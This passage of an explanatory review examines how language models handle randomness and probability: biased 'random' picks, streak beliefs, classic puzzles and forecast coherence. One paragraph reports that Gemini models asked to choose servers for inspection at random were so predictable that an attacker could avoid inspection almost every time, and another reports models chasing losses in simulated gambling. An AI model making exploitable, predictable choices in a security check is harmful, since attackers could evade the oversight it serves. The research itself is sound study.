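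Foster searched the models' reasoning for phrases of this kind. Nemotron wrote in 88% of its replies that it couldn't randomise, and Qwen3.8 did so in 68%. Gemma 4 did so in only 5%, but in 65% it described the outcome of an imaginary draw. If those draws had been real, hundreds of them would have picked the less likely letter at uneven odds, but Gemma 4 never chose it. Imagining a coin or a die doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to choose how it lands.

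### Why this is not the human mistake

People are known for probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is correct. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two buttons, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone who always presses the better button wins 70% of the time, while someone who presses it only 70% of the time wins .7² + .3² = 58% of the time.

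A similar problem gives people the odds in advance, as Foster's prompts do. *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language* describes ten pairs of cups, each with one blue cup and one yellow. Seven of the blue cups and three of the yellow ones hide a five-dollar bill, and participants choose one cup from each pair. Most people choose seven blue cups and three yellow ones, which wins $29 on average, although choosing all ten blue cups would win $35.

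Matching is a mistake in these tasks, but Foster instructed the models to do it. A person who matched out of habit in Foster's task would correctly choose a letter with a probability of one third about a third of the time. The models instead did what would have won the most money in the cup problem. Their error is the opposite of the human one, so a model trained to imitate people's choices in such tasks would probably have followed Foster's instructions better.

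People don't match the odds in every task, which complicates the contrast. In Saldana and colleagues' experiment with two options and 70/30 odds, participants chose the better option about 70% of the time at first, but significantly more often by halfway through the 240 trials. With three options, they moved further towards always choosing the best one. Still, according to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, people rarely choose the likelier option every time, even though typical experiments run for hundreds or thousands of trials. Most of Foster's models chose the likelier option every time, from the first choice.

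Memory also complicates the comparison, because people in these experiments make a series of choices and can keep the overall proportions in mind, whereas a model in an independent call has only the prompt. When shown their earlier choices, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled quotas, which looks much more like human matching. But the other four models still chose the likelier letter almost every time, so a lack of memory can't fully explain the difference from people.

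### When the likeliest answer is good enough

Someone who asks a model for a random number only once may see no problem with this bias. For most purposes, 7 is as good as any other number, and the user won't know that the model would have given it to nearly everyone. Yang and Zhang accept that no single answer of this kind is objectively wrong. If the user wants a prediction instead of a random choice, a model that always gives the most likely answer will be correct most often.

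This defence fails when someone combines many answers. In the gene problem, suppose another 500 reads match both genes equally well. If a model assigns 40% of them to gene A, the totals become 1,200 for A and 1,800 for B, and A keeps its 40% share. If it assigns all of them to gene B, as the tested models nearly did, the totals become 1,000 and 2,000, and A's share falls to 33%. Assigning any one of these reads to B is reasonable, but assigning them all to B makes it look twice as active as A. Sets of quiz questions and simulated surveys can go wrong in the same way.

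It can also fail for a single choice if people have a stake in the result. Suppose a club uses GPT-4o to draw the winner of a raffle with 100 tickets. Based on Jang and colleagues' figures, the holder of ticket 42 would have a 78% chance of winning instead of 1%. The draw would be unfair to the other 99 ticket holders, even though nobody could tell from the one result.

The defence is weakest when an opponent can learn the model's habits. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. An attack succeeds if the model inspects a different server, so it would succeed 75% of the time against a random choice with equal odds. But Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70% of its 1,024 calls and server D in only 0.1%, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time. Against the other two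 models, the best attack would succeed at least 96.6% of the time. Using the model only once would offer little protection, because the attacker could learn its habits beforehand by sending the same prompt to the same model.

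## Do models expect streaks to end or to continue?

Since at least 2023, large models asked about a fair coin have answered correctly that heads and tails are still equally likely on the next flip. When shown a run of outcomes from an unknown source, they tend to predict that it will continue, which is closer to the hot hand belief than to the gambler's fallacy. The evidence is thin because most of it comes from models released between 2022 and early 2025, and few researchers seem to have shown a current model a long streak from a source described as fair.

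### When people expect each

Gamblers sometimes bet against a streak and sometimes follow it. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites an analysis of casino security footage in which roulette players bet more on a colour after a long streak of the other one. In a simulated blackjack game described in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020), players bet more after a series of wins than after a series of losses.

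According to *Belief revision in quantum decision theory* (2008), the psychologists Burns and Corpus found that people are more likely to expect a streak to continue when they think something other than chance is producing it. The same person can therefore expect red after five blacks at roulette and a sixth basket after a basketball player makes five in a row.

Psychologists have used representativeness to explain both the expectation that a streak will end and the expectation that it will continue. Gerd Gigerenzer objected that one principle shouldn't account for two opposite results. The economists Rabin and Vayanos offer a way to connect them. Someone who is sure that a streak must end, and then sees it continue, may conclude that the odds have changed. A gambler who keeps winning decides that it is a lucky day, so the gambler's fallacy leads to a belief in the hot hand.

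### Whether these are errors at all

Hahn and Warren point out that unbroken runs are less likely to turn up in a short series. In four flips, for example, HHT appears in four of the 16 possible sequences (HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT), but HHH appears in only three (HHHH, HHHT and THHH). Waiting for two heads and then betting on tails still gives no advantage, because the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails.

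Farmer and colleagues add that the belief is correct for some processes, such as drawing balls from an urn without replacement. They also show that a person who sees only short stretches of outcomes could hardly tell this process from drawing with replacement.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*. He considers people who don't know whether a process tends to switch or repeat, and who update their beliefs correctly as they watch one whose outcomes are in fact independent. They rule out "streaky" explanations faster than "switchy" ones, so most of them expect too many switches for a while. If their memory is limited, they keep expecting too many however much they see. They also expect a switch after a short streak and a continuation after a long one, as people do in experiments. This may excuse the gambler's fallacy in someone who is unsure how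 a process works, but not in someone who knows the coin is fair.

In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky found that basketball players shot about as well after hits as after misses, and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. Thirty years later, the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo defended the belief by pointing out a bias in this kind of comparison. The bias appears even in three flips of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible series have a flip that follows a head. The share of heads among such flips is 1 in HHH and THH, ½ in HHT, and 0 in HTH, HTT and THT. The average over the six series is 2.5/6, or 42%. Pooling these flips across the six series gives four heads out of eight, or 50%.

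When researchers average over short records, a player with no hot hand should therefore seem to shoot slightly worse after hits, so equal rates after hits and misses are evidence of a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo also think the bias helps explain the gambler's fallacy, because gamblers remember many short games and weight them equally. *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (2015), a critique of their work, calls such thinking intuitive but incorrect. The bias also affects tests of models, since a researcher who calculated how often a model repeats heads in each of many short series, and then averaged the results, would find too much switching even in perfectly random output.

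The right prediction after a streak depends on what the observer knows about the source. If the coin is fair, the chance of heads is ½ after any streak. If the coin could have any bias, and all biases were equally likely beforehand, the chance is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads in a row. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that Llama 3 assigned heads a probability of .74 after four heads, which is far too high for a fair coin but slightly too low for one whose bias is unknown.

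### Questions about fair coins and small samples

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 that an unbiased coin had been tossed 150 times and the last toss was a head, then asked for the probability of a tail on the next toss. The four most advanced large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) each answered correctly all 100 times they were asked.

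This test is easy because one head is hardly a streak and the word "unbiased" reveals the answer. The question also asks for a probability, and according to Dorst, people commit the gambler's fallacy less often when they give probabilities than when they predict outcomes. A model that answers one half could still predict tails every time.

The same study included the problem of the two hospitals. Three of the four models always answered that the smaller hospital would have more days with over 60% boys, and Llama 3 did so 88% of the time. They did less well on two similar problems that are not so famous:

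- Post office A registers 25 men a day and post office B registers 100. The question is which will have more days with an average height of six feet or more. Llama 3 gave the usual human answer, which is wrong, all 100 times, and the other three models were always right.
- Two urns hold the same mix of red and green beads. The small one has 10 beads and the large one has 100. Someone draws nine beads from the small urn or 15 from the large one, putting each bead back, and has to guess the majority colour. The 15 draws are more informative, but GPT-4 preferred the small urn every time. The other three models chose correctly.

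All three problems depend on larger samples varying less, so a model that had learned this as a general rule should have solved them all. Familiar wording probably helped with the hospital problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found a similar gap in much newer models. The latest commercial models no longer made the errors reported in earlier studies of classic cognitive tests, but their accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised well-known probability paradoxes. A right answer to a textbook question about streaks is therefore weak evidence that a model would answer an unfamiliar one correctly.

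### From random flips to a fixed pattern

A model's predictions can also show what it expects, without anyone asking it about probability. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of GPT-3.5 on increasingly long sequences that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. In one task, the model had to judge whether a sequence came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. For all nine patterns, it was confident that short sequences were random, but as the sequences got longer, it abruptly became confident that they were not.

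In the other task, the model continued the sequence, and the researchers added up the probability it gave to continuations that fitted the pattern. Only three of the 64 possible six-flip continuations do. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote random-looking continuations after a few flips, but followed the pattern with near certainty after more.

Bigelow and colleagues take the abrupt change as a sign that the model picks the single most likely explanation instead of averaging over several. But averaging can also produce a fairly quick change. Suppose an observer initially thinks randomness is 1,000 times as likely as a certain pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the pattern's odds, since a fair coin would match it only half the time. The pattern's probability is then 6% after six flips, 51% after ten and 94% after 14. Correct reasoning would therefore produce a switch over several flips,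 and only a much sharper switch would count against averaging.

The paper also reports a "gambler's fallacy bias" in GPT-3.5, meaning that the model avoided long runs in sequences it wrote itself. Bigelow and colleagues imitated this with a simple rule that, for a fair coin, sets the chance of heads at one minus the share of heads in the last five flips, so four heads out of five lower it to 20%. The rule fitted GPT-3.5's sequences better than independent flips did. GPT-3.5 therefore behaved as if heads made tails more likely when it was generating flips, yet it continued a regular pattern when it was shown one. An unbroken run of heads is also a regular pattern, so a model of this kind might well expect a switch after a short streak and a continuation after a long one, like Dorst's observers.

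Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing streaks in *BayesBench*. They showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one at a time, and asked for a prediction after each. The coin landed on heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They compared the probability each model gave to the answer "heads" with the formula for a coin of unknown bias. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the formula gives 76/102, or about 75%.

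The models usually shifted their estimates in the direction of the evidence, so they didn't treat the rarer side as due. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models were more like the people in the classic experiments on which the test is based, who typically adjusted their estimates too little when working out which of two bags a series of poker chips came from.

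The larger models' error may be partly due to the question. The prompt asked them to predict the next flip, and the best prediction for a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time is always heads. As in the single-choice tests, a model that nearly always picks the likelier answer gives it a probability close to 100%, whatever bias it would estimate for the coin if asked.

### Forecasts that carry the past too far

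Bini and colleagues tested a different kind of persistence with charts of a fluctuating number. Each value equals a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. If ρ is 0, the values are independent draws, and if it is 0.8, high values tend to follow high values. The models saw 40 values on a chart and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds.

A model's forecasts imply a value of ρ. If the true ρ is 0.2, the long-run average is 0 and the latest value is 30, the best forecast is 0.2 × 30 = 6. A forecast of 18 implies a ρ of 0.6. When GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value, their forecasts implied a ρ close to the true one. Forecasts from the smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied a ρ that was too high, especially when the true ρ was low. People made the same mistake in the experiment that Bini and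 colleagues copied. When the values are independent, this mistake means forecasting another high number after a high one, so these models erred in the opposite direction from the gambler's fallacy.

The large models' five-step-ahead forecasts also seemed to imply too much persistence, as people's do. This result is less convincing because estimating the persistence, ρ, from these forecasts involves taking a fifth root. A forecast that kept 1% of the latest value would imply a ρ of .01^(1/5), or about 0.4, so a tiny error in the forecast can look like a large error in the model's belief about persistence.

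Telling the large models which equation produced the series, but not the value of ρ, made their next-step forecasts worse, while the same information did not affect people's forecasts.

### What models write about streaks and how they bet

Gambling experiments let researchers compare a model's explanations with its bets. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so players lost an average of 10% of each bet. The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, started with $100 and could stop at any time. They went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games when every bet was $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could choose the amount.

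When models could choose how much to bet, the share of their money that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. These rises are not clear evidence of a belief that a win is due after a loss, or of confidence after a win, because the measure counts every decrease as zero. A model that alternated between betting 10% and 20% of its money, regardless of the results, would show an average rise of 50%. The share also rises after a loss if the model bets the same amount again, because it has less money left.

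The models' explanations suggest another motive, recovering losses, which five of the six models mentioned more often when they could choose their bets. A model can try to win its money back without believing that its chances have improved. Some explanations mentioned streaks, but not always as a reason to expect a change. After three losses in a row, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote of "a potential cold streak", which if anything suggests more losses to come.

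Lee and colleagues' keyword counts can't show which belief was more common. One of their lists for the gambler's fallacy includes "due" wins as well as "hot" and "cold" machines, but a hot machine is one that supposedly keeps paying. The researchers also note that nobody has checked the keyword rules against human readers' judgments. And the prompts drew attention to streaks, with lines such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses."

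Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, used a slot machine on which the gambler's fallacy would have been correct, because the chance of a payout started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. GPT-4.1 played this machine and two with fixed odds, without knowing how any of them worked. It rated the changing machine's fairness at 55 out of 100 on average, almost the same as the 54 it gave the fixed machine with a 35% chance of a payout.

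The role Dubedy assigned to the model had a much larger effect than the machine. GPT-4.1 played 37 rounds on average as a poor person but only one as a rich person, so it had almost no results to learn from in the rich role. As a poor person, it also tended to bet less in the rounds it rated as riskier, and its risk ratings hardly changed as the results came in. Dubedy asked the model to rate risk and fairness and to give an expected reward, but not to estimate the chance of winning the next round, so the experiment can't show whether the model ever expected a win because of earlier losses.

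## Do models fall for the classic puzzles of conditional probability?

Early chatbots often fell for these puzzles, and many of their wrong answers were the ones people give. By 2024 the best large models solved most of the puzzles in their published wording, and models tested in 2026 solved nearly all of them. They do worse when the same problem is set in a new story, and some of their mistakes now come from applying a textbook correction to a problem it doesn't fit.

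### A taxi, a bank teller and three doors

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The cab problem, a standard test in psychology, involves calculating one. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's taxis, 15% are blue and 85% are green. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that this witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

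A common answer is 80%, but the correct one is 41%. Out of 100 such accidents, about 15 would involve blue taxis and 85 green ones. The witness would call 12 of the blue taxis blue, but would also call 17 of the green ones blue. Only 12 of the 29 reports of a blue taxi would be right. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(blue | report) = P(report | blue) × P(blue) / P(report) = (.8 × .15) / (.8 × .15 + .2 × .85) = .12/.29 = .41

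The rule is often easier to use with odds. Before the witness speaks, the odds that the taxi is blue are 15 to 85. The report is four times as likely if the taxi is blue as if it isn't (.8/.2), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 60 to 85, which is again a probability of 41%.

Someone who answers 80% has ignored the 15%, which is base-rate neglect. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) describes a similar mistake among doctors, who confuse how often people with a disease test positive with how often people who test positive have it. Shavit also notes that some psychologists dispute how universal the error is, and that most demonstrations of it use low base rates.

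In the Linda problem, people read about a single, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and campaigned for social justice as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second option, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is that people judge by representativeness, and the second option sounds more like Linda. Some psychologists think people misread the word "and", or average the probability that she is a bank teller with the probability that she is a feminist.

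In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door the contestant didn't pick, reveals a goat, and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is right one time in three and the host can show a goat either way. Many people think instead that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant received thousands of letters after she published a version of the problem in 1990. According to *Probability and Ambiguity* (2024), even the mathematician Paul Erdős couldn't believe the answer.

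The right answers to these puzzles, like the answer to the two-hospitals problem, have been in print for decades, so a model could reproduce them from its training data.

### Early errors and better answers

The older models' mistakes on the Linda problem resembled people's but were more consistent. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) tested models on a variant that earlier researchers had written to avoid the familiar text. In it, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat is reading in a café, and the model must choose whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each wrongly chose the second answer all 20 times. Gemini declined to answer 19 times and chose the second answer once. In the earlier researchers' study, people had done better than GPT-3.5.

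The models' mistake is partly excusable because the woman in the problem is already reading. In its explanation, GPT-4 used this as evidence that she likes to read. If she certainly did, the two answers would be equally probable, so choosing the second would be a smaller mistake than in the original problem, but the second would still not be more probable.

Bini and colleagues asked models questions from the psychology literature, in nearly the original wording, and found that larger and newer models did better. Their ten questions about beliefs covered samples, coin tosses, base rates, conjunctions, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), confirmation bias and overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer on all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on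 two.

All four large models answered the conjunction question correctly in all 100 runs, and three did the same on the base-rate question. Claude 3 Opus got the base-rate question wrong every time, but only 10% of its answers matched the usual human mistake. The other 90% were wrong in some other way, so a model can fail a test of a human bias without having that bias.

Larger versions of the same models were less rational, and more like people, on questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble.

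Another test from the same period shows how much the models' performance depended on the question. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) first gave models problems like the cab problem, which supplied all the numbers. The leading models did better than people. Li and Rui then left out one number. They told the models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, and had drawn one at random. The models read the description, of a man called Jason, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. In another version, 25 of the professors were in computer science and 75 in the humanities.

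Nobody can say exactly how strongly a description of Jason points to computer science, but Li and Rui's method doesn't require that number. If the description multiplies the odds that he is a computer scientist by D, those odds should be 3 × D when there are 75 computer scientists and ⅓ × D when there are 25. The ratio of the first to the second is 9, whatever D is. A model that ignored the base rate would give the same odds both times, for a ratio of 1.

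The human experiments that Li and Rui used for comparison had a 70/30 split, so the correct ratio was 5.4. To put people and models on one scale, the table shows the weight w for which the ratio in their answers equals 9ʷ for models or 5.4ʷ for people. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight of 0 means the base rate had no effect.

| | Uninformative description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
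|---|---|---|---|
| People | .48 | .41 | .41 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | .08 | .01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | .10 | .02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .99 | .24 | .12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .84 | .43 | .11 |
| Mistral Large | .50 | .22 | .00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | .19 | .21 |

People gave the base rate a bit less than half its proper weight, whatever the description. Most of the models gave it full weight when the description was useless and very little when it fitted a stereotype. These models underweighted the base rate only with some descriptions, but when they did, they usually underweighted it more than people did.

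The models could apply Bayes' rule to Jason, since replacing the word "indicate" with "compute" in the prompt was enough to reverse the bias. They did worse when they had to supply the base rate themselves. GPT-4o gave a figure of 2% to 4% when asked separately what share of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but it used base rates of 10% to 30% when it had to judge whether a particular student was in that field. Evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises a probability of 3% to 11%, but it raises 20% to 50%.

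### Linda and Bob

If a model has learned why a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, the name used in the problem shouldn't affect its answer. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when the wording of a problem changes but its logic doesn't.

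The researchers gave each model pairs of problems that differed only in wording. By chance, a model will solve only one problem in some pairs, so they compared the number of pairs in which it solved only the original with the number in which it solved only the altered version. If wording makes no difference, these two numbers should be about equal. If they are 60 and 30, for example, the test statistic is (60 − 30)/√(60 + 30) = 3.2, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 600 tests.

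In one experiment, each prompt contained a solved example followed by a new conjunction problem. The example was either the Linda problem or the same problem about someone called Bob. Across 500 problems, every model did worse after the Bob example, even though the new problem was the same. The name "Linda" apparently helped the models recognise the kind of trick.

Two other experiments changed the questions themselves:

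- One question described Kai, a community leader who cares about preserving his cultural heritage. The models did better when the extra detail was that Kai was learning the ukulele than when he belonged to cultural preservation groups.
- The models also did better when a question about a celebrity, such as Taylor Swift, used an ordinary name instead.

Jiang and colleagues count all of these effects as token bias, but the effects differ in what they imply about whether the error is human. Representativeness predicts the result for Kai, because people are tempted to choose the conjunction when it includes a detail that fits the description. Changing Linda's name in a worked example, however, would probably affect only people who had studied the problem before, and most people have never heard of it.

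### New stories for old problems

The models in that study are now old, and most didn't reason at length before answering. In 2026, Avena and colleagues tested newer models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They ran each model with and without reasoning, for 16 configurations in total. The test had 50 standard exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems, and each configuration answered every question four times.

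Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. Nine configurations got over 99% of the standard exercises right. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive problems, with 84%. Reasoning made little difference on the standard exercises but usually helped a lot on the counterintuitive ones, the one exception being Mistral Large 3.

Some of the counterintuitive problems are reworked versions of famous ones. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) gives all 20 with solutions. In the reworked cab problem, a basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch 85% of the time takes an apple and says it is green. The chance that he is right is (.85 × .1)/(.85 × .1 + .15 × .9) = 17/44, or 39%. In the reworked Linda problem, three of Alice's dogs are well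 behaved, and the question is whether a fourth, Hercules, is more likely to be a bad dog or a bad but well-groomed dog.

The models were almost perfect on the original versions, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group can reverse when the groups are combined. Performance fell by over 20% on average on the disguised versions, and the configurations without reasoning again did worst.

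This decline doesn't mean that the models had only memorised answers. One of the 20 problems has 9,999 fair coins and one that always lands heads. The host draws nine coins at random and tosses each ten times, and all 90 tosses come up heads. The probability that the odd coin is among the nine is only 48%, though the result may seem to prove that it is. At least eight of the nine coins must be fair, so the odd coin's presence only removes the need for one more fair coin to land heads ten times. That makes the result 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. The odds were 9 to 9,991 before the tosses, so they become 9,216 to 9,991. A model is unlikely to have seen the answer in a textbook. To get it, the model would have to recall a method and apply it to new facts, as most students do.

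Avena and colleagues also added wrong suggestions to the prompts. A wrong answer typical of human intuition reduced the models' accuracy by 11% on average, while adding a faulty argument of the kind a person might make reduced it by only 7%. A wrong answer and explanation that one of the models had produced reduced it by 34%, which would lower an accuracy of .59 to .39. Every configuration lost some accuracy, and reasoning gave no clear protection.

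The models were much better at resisting human-style arguments than incorrect explanations written by models. If they had simply inherited human misconceptions, the human-style arguments should have been especially persuasive. However, the model-written explanations may just have been better written, because the researchers took each one from the best-performing model that had got the problem wrong.

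### The golden sheep

One problem in the set reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem, so it distinguishes models that work through the rules from models that recognise the story. The three doors hide a car and two sheep. One of the sheep, the golden sheep, belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune for its return, so the contestant wants it rather than the car. The contestant can recognise the golden sheep, but the host doesn't know that either sheep is special.

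The contestant picks a door. The host then opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both of the others do, and reveals the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch?

In 300 games, the contestant would start with each prize about 100 times:

- If the first door hides the golden sheep, the host has to show the ordinary one. This happens in all 100 games.
- If the first door hides the ordinary sheep, the host has to show the golden one, so none of these games match what the contestant saw.
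- If the first door hides the car, the host can show either sheep and shows the ordinary one in about 50 games.

The ordinary sheep therefore appears in 150 games, and the golden sheep is behind the first door in 100 of them. This gives the first door a 100/150 = 2/3 chance of hiding the golden sheep, so the contestant should stay.

In the standard problem, the host can reveal a goat whatever the contestant has picked, so seeing one doesn't change the chance that the first door hides the car. Here, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the first door hides the golden one, but has only an even chance of revealing it if the first door hides the car. Seeing the ordinary sheep is therefore evidence that the first door hides the golden one.

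Several of the models that Avena and colleagues tested answered "switch" in a game where switching is bad advice. The usual human mistake is to think that the two closed doors are equally likely and that switching therefore makes no difference. A person who made that mistake but preferred to stick with the first choice would get the right answer by luck. Experts have been telling the public to switch since 1990, so the models probably learned their error from human text that corrects people's intuition.

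Researchers have found similar behaviour with puzzles unrelated to probability. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", famous puzzles edited slightly to make the solution trivial. Gemini answered the edited version of a well-known puzzle about 100 lockers with 10, the answer to the original. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), 11 leading models were close to perfect on familiar logic puzzles but did much worse than people on altered ones.

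A more recent test suggests that this varies a lot between models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that looked like riddles but had no trick. On average, the models still looked for a trick in 49.7% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the questions literally, while each of the other eight looked for a trick more than a third of the time.

### How far the twenty problems can be trusted

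The gap between .96 and .59 is large, but the second figure depends on only 20 problems, each worth five percentage points. For a model with an accuracy of .84, the standard error from the choice of problems could be as high as √(.84 × .16/20), or about eight points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Some of the low scores come from the length of the calculations rather than from faulty intuition. In one problem, two players check 100 hidden coins in different orders, and the published solution adds up probabilities over nearly a hundred possible end points. The researchers found that models were more accurate on multiple-choice questions, partly because they tended to avoid the longer calculations when they had to supply the answer themselves.

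At least two of the published answers are also debatable. In one problem, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of them is a petunia. The published answer for the chance that both are petunias is ½, which is correct if Bob happened to glimpse one plant. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the chance is ⅓.

In the other problem, one envelope holds a prize and a second holds half as much. The prize is a random whole number up to a maximum, which is itself random and lies between 10 and 25 million. Alice opens an envelope and finds 8 million. In the published solution, switching would give her 8.06 million on average, but this counts the money in whole millions. If the maximum and the prize can be any whole number of currency units, as the wording suggests, the average is 7.93 million and Alice should keep what she has. But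 even if every model lost all its points on both problems, this would account for only 10 of the 41 points the models lost on average.

Some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle in their answers to the disguised version, so the decline of over 20% may understate how much models relied on familiar wording. It may also overstate that reliance, since a new story can make a problem harder to follow even for someone who has never seen the original. Only a comparison with people who don't know the classic puzzles could separate the two effects.

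Avena and colleagues didn't test any people, so their results can't show whether .59 is worse than human performance. It could well be better, because they chose the problems to mislead human intuition. Their averages also don't show how often the models' wrong answers were the ones a person would have given.

Their results are also weak evidence about the strongest models available now. They tested no Anthropic models and ran the reasoning models at medium effort. ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 are older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 models that Foster tested in November 2026. The leading models of late 2026 would probably score well above .59 on the same problems, given how much reasoning helped and how far the best configuration was above the average. But a higher score would be less informative now than in June, because the problems and their solutions are public and newer models may have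 trained on them.

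## Are a model's probabilities consistent enough for forecasting?

A model's probabilities are consistent enough for single forecasts. In the summer of 2026, a contest between the best forecasting bots and a team of professional human forecasters ended in a statistical tie. But a model that answers related questions in separate calls often gives probabilities that can't all be right, such as 35% for an event and 88% for its opposite. Models do much better when they can see their earlier answers, reason at length and run code.

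### A bet the forecaster can't win

Probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, and accurate if they match what happens. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is coherent but inaccurate. If a set of probabilities is incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, and anyone can detect this before the event happens, though not which one is wrong.

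*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate will win an election by at least 1 percentage point and a 50% chance that the candidate will win by at least 5. Every win by at least 5 points is also a win by at least 1, so the larger win can't be more probable. People make the same mistake in the Linda problem.

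Suppose the forecaster will trade at prices that match these probabilities. Ticket A pays $1 if the candidate wins by at least 1 point, and ticket B pays $1 if the candidate wins by at least 5. The forecaster should sell ticket A for 40 cents and buy ticket B for 50 cents. An opponent who makes both trades with the forecaster is 10 cents ahead before the election.

| Result | Forecaster pays on A | Forecaster receives on B | Forecaster's total |
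|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5 points or more | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Wins by 1 point or more, but less than 5 | $1 | $0 | −$1.10 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

The forecaster loses at least 10 cents whatever happens. Gamblers and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate language models, measuring incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the election example this is 5 cents, because the opponent is guaranteed 10 cents from two $1 tickets. Andrews also warns that a model's probabilities can be perfectly coherent and still be badly wrong.

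Incoherence also lowers accuracy. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Changing both election forecasts to 45% would improve their combined score whatever the election result. If the candidate wins by 5 points, for example, the sum of the squared errors falls from .6² + .5² = .61 to .55² + .55² = .605. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) notes that mathematicians have proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent one that is closer to the truth.

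This guarantee applies to the forecasts as a set, so one of them can still get worse. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, moving the first forecast from 40% to 45% makes it less accurate.

### The pull towards one half

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which are now old. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of A, of B, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as these:

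P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When people supply the probabilities, sums that add and subtract the same number of terms average close to zero. Sums with one more added term than subtracted terms are positive on average, and sums with two more are about twice as large. All four models showed this pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less from zero, but neither of these larger models was fully coherent.

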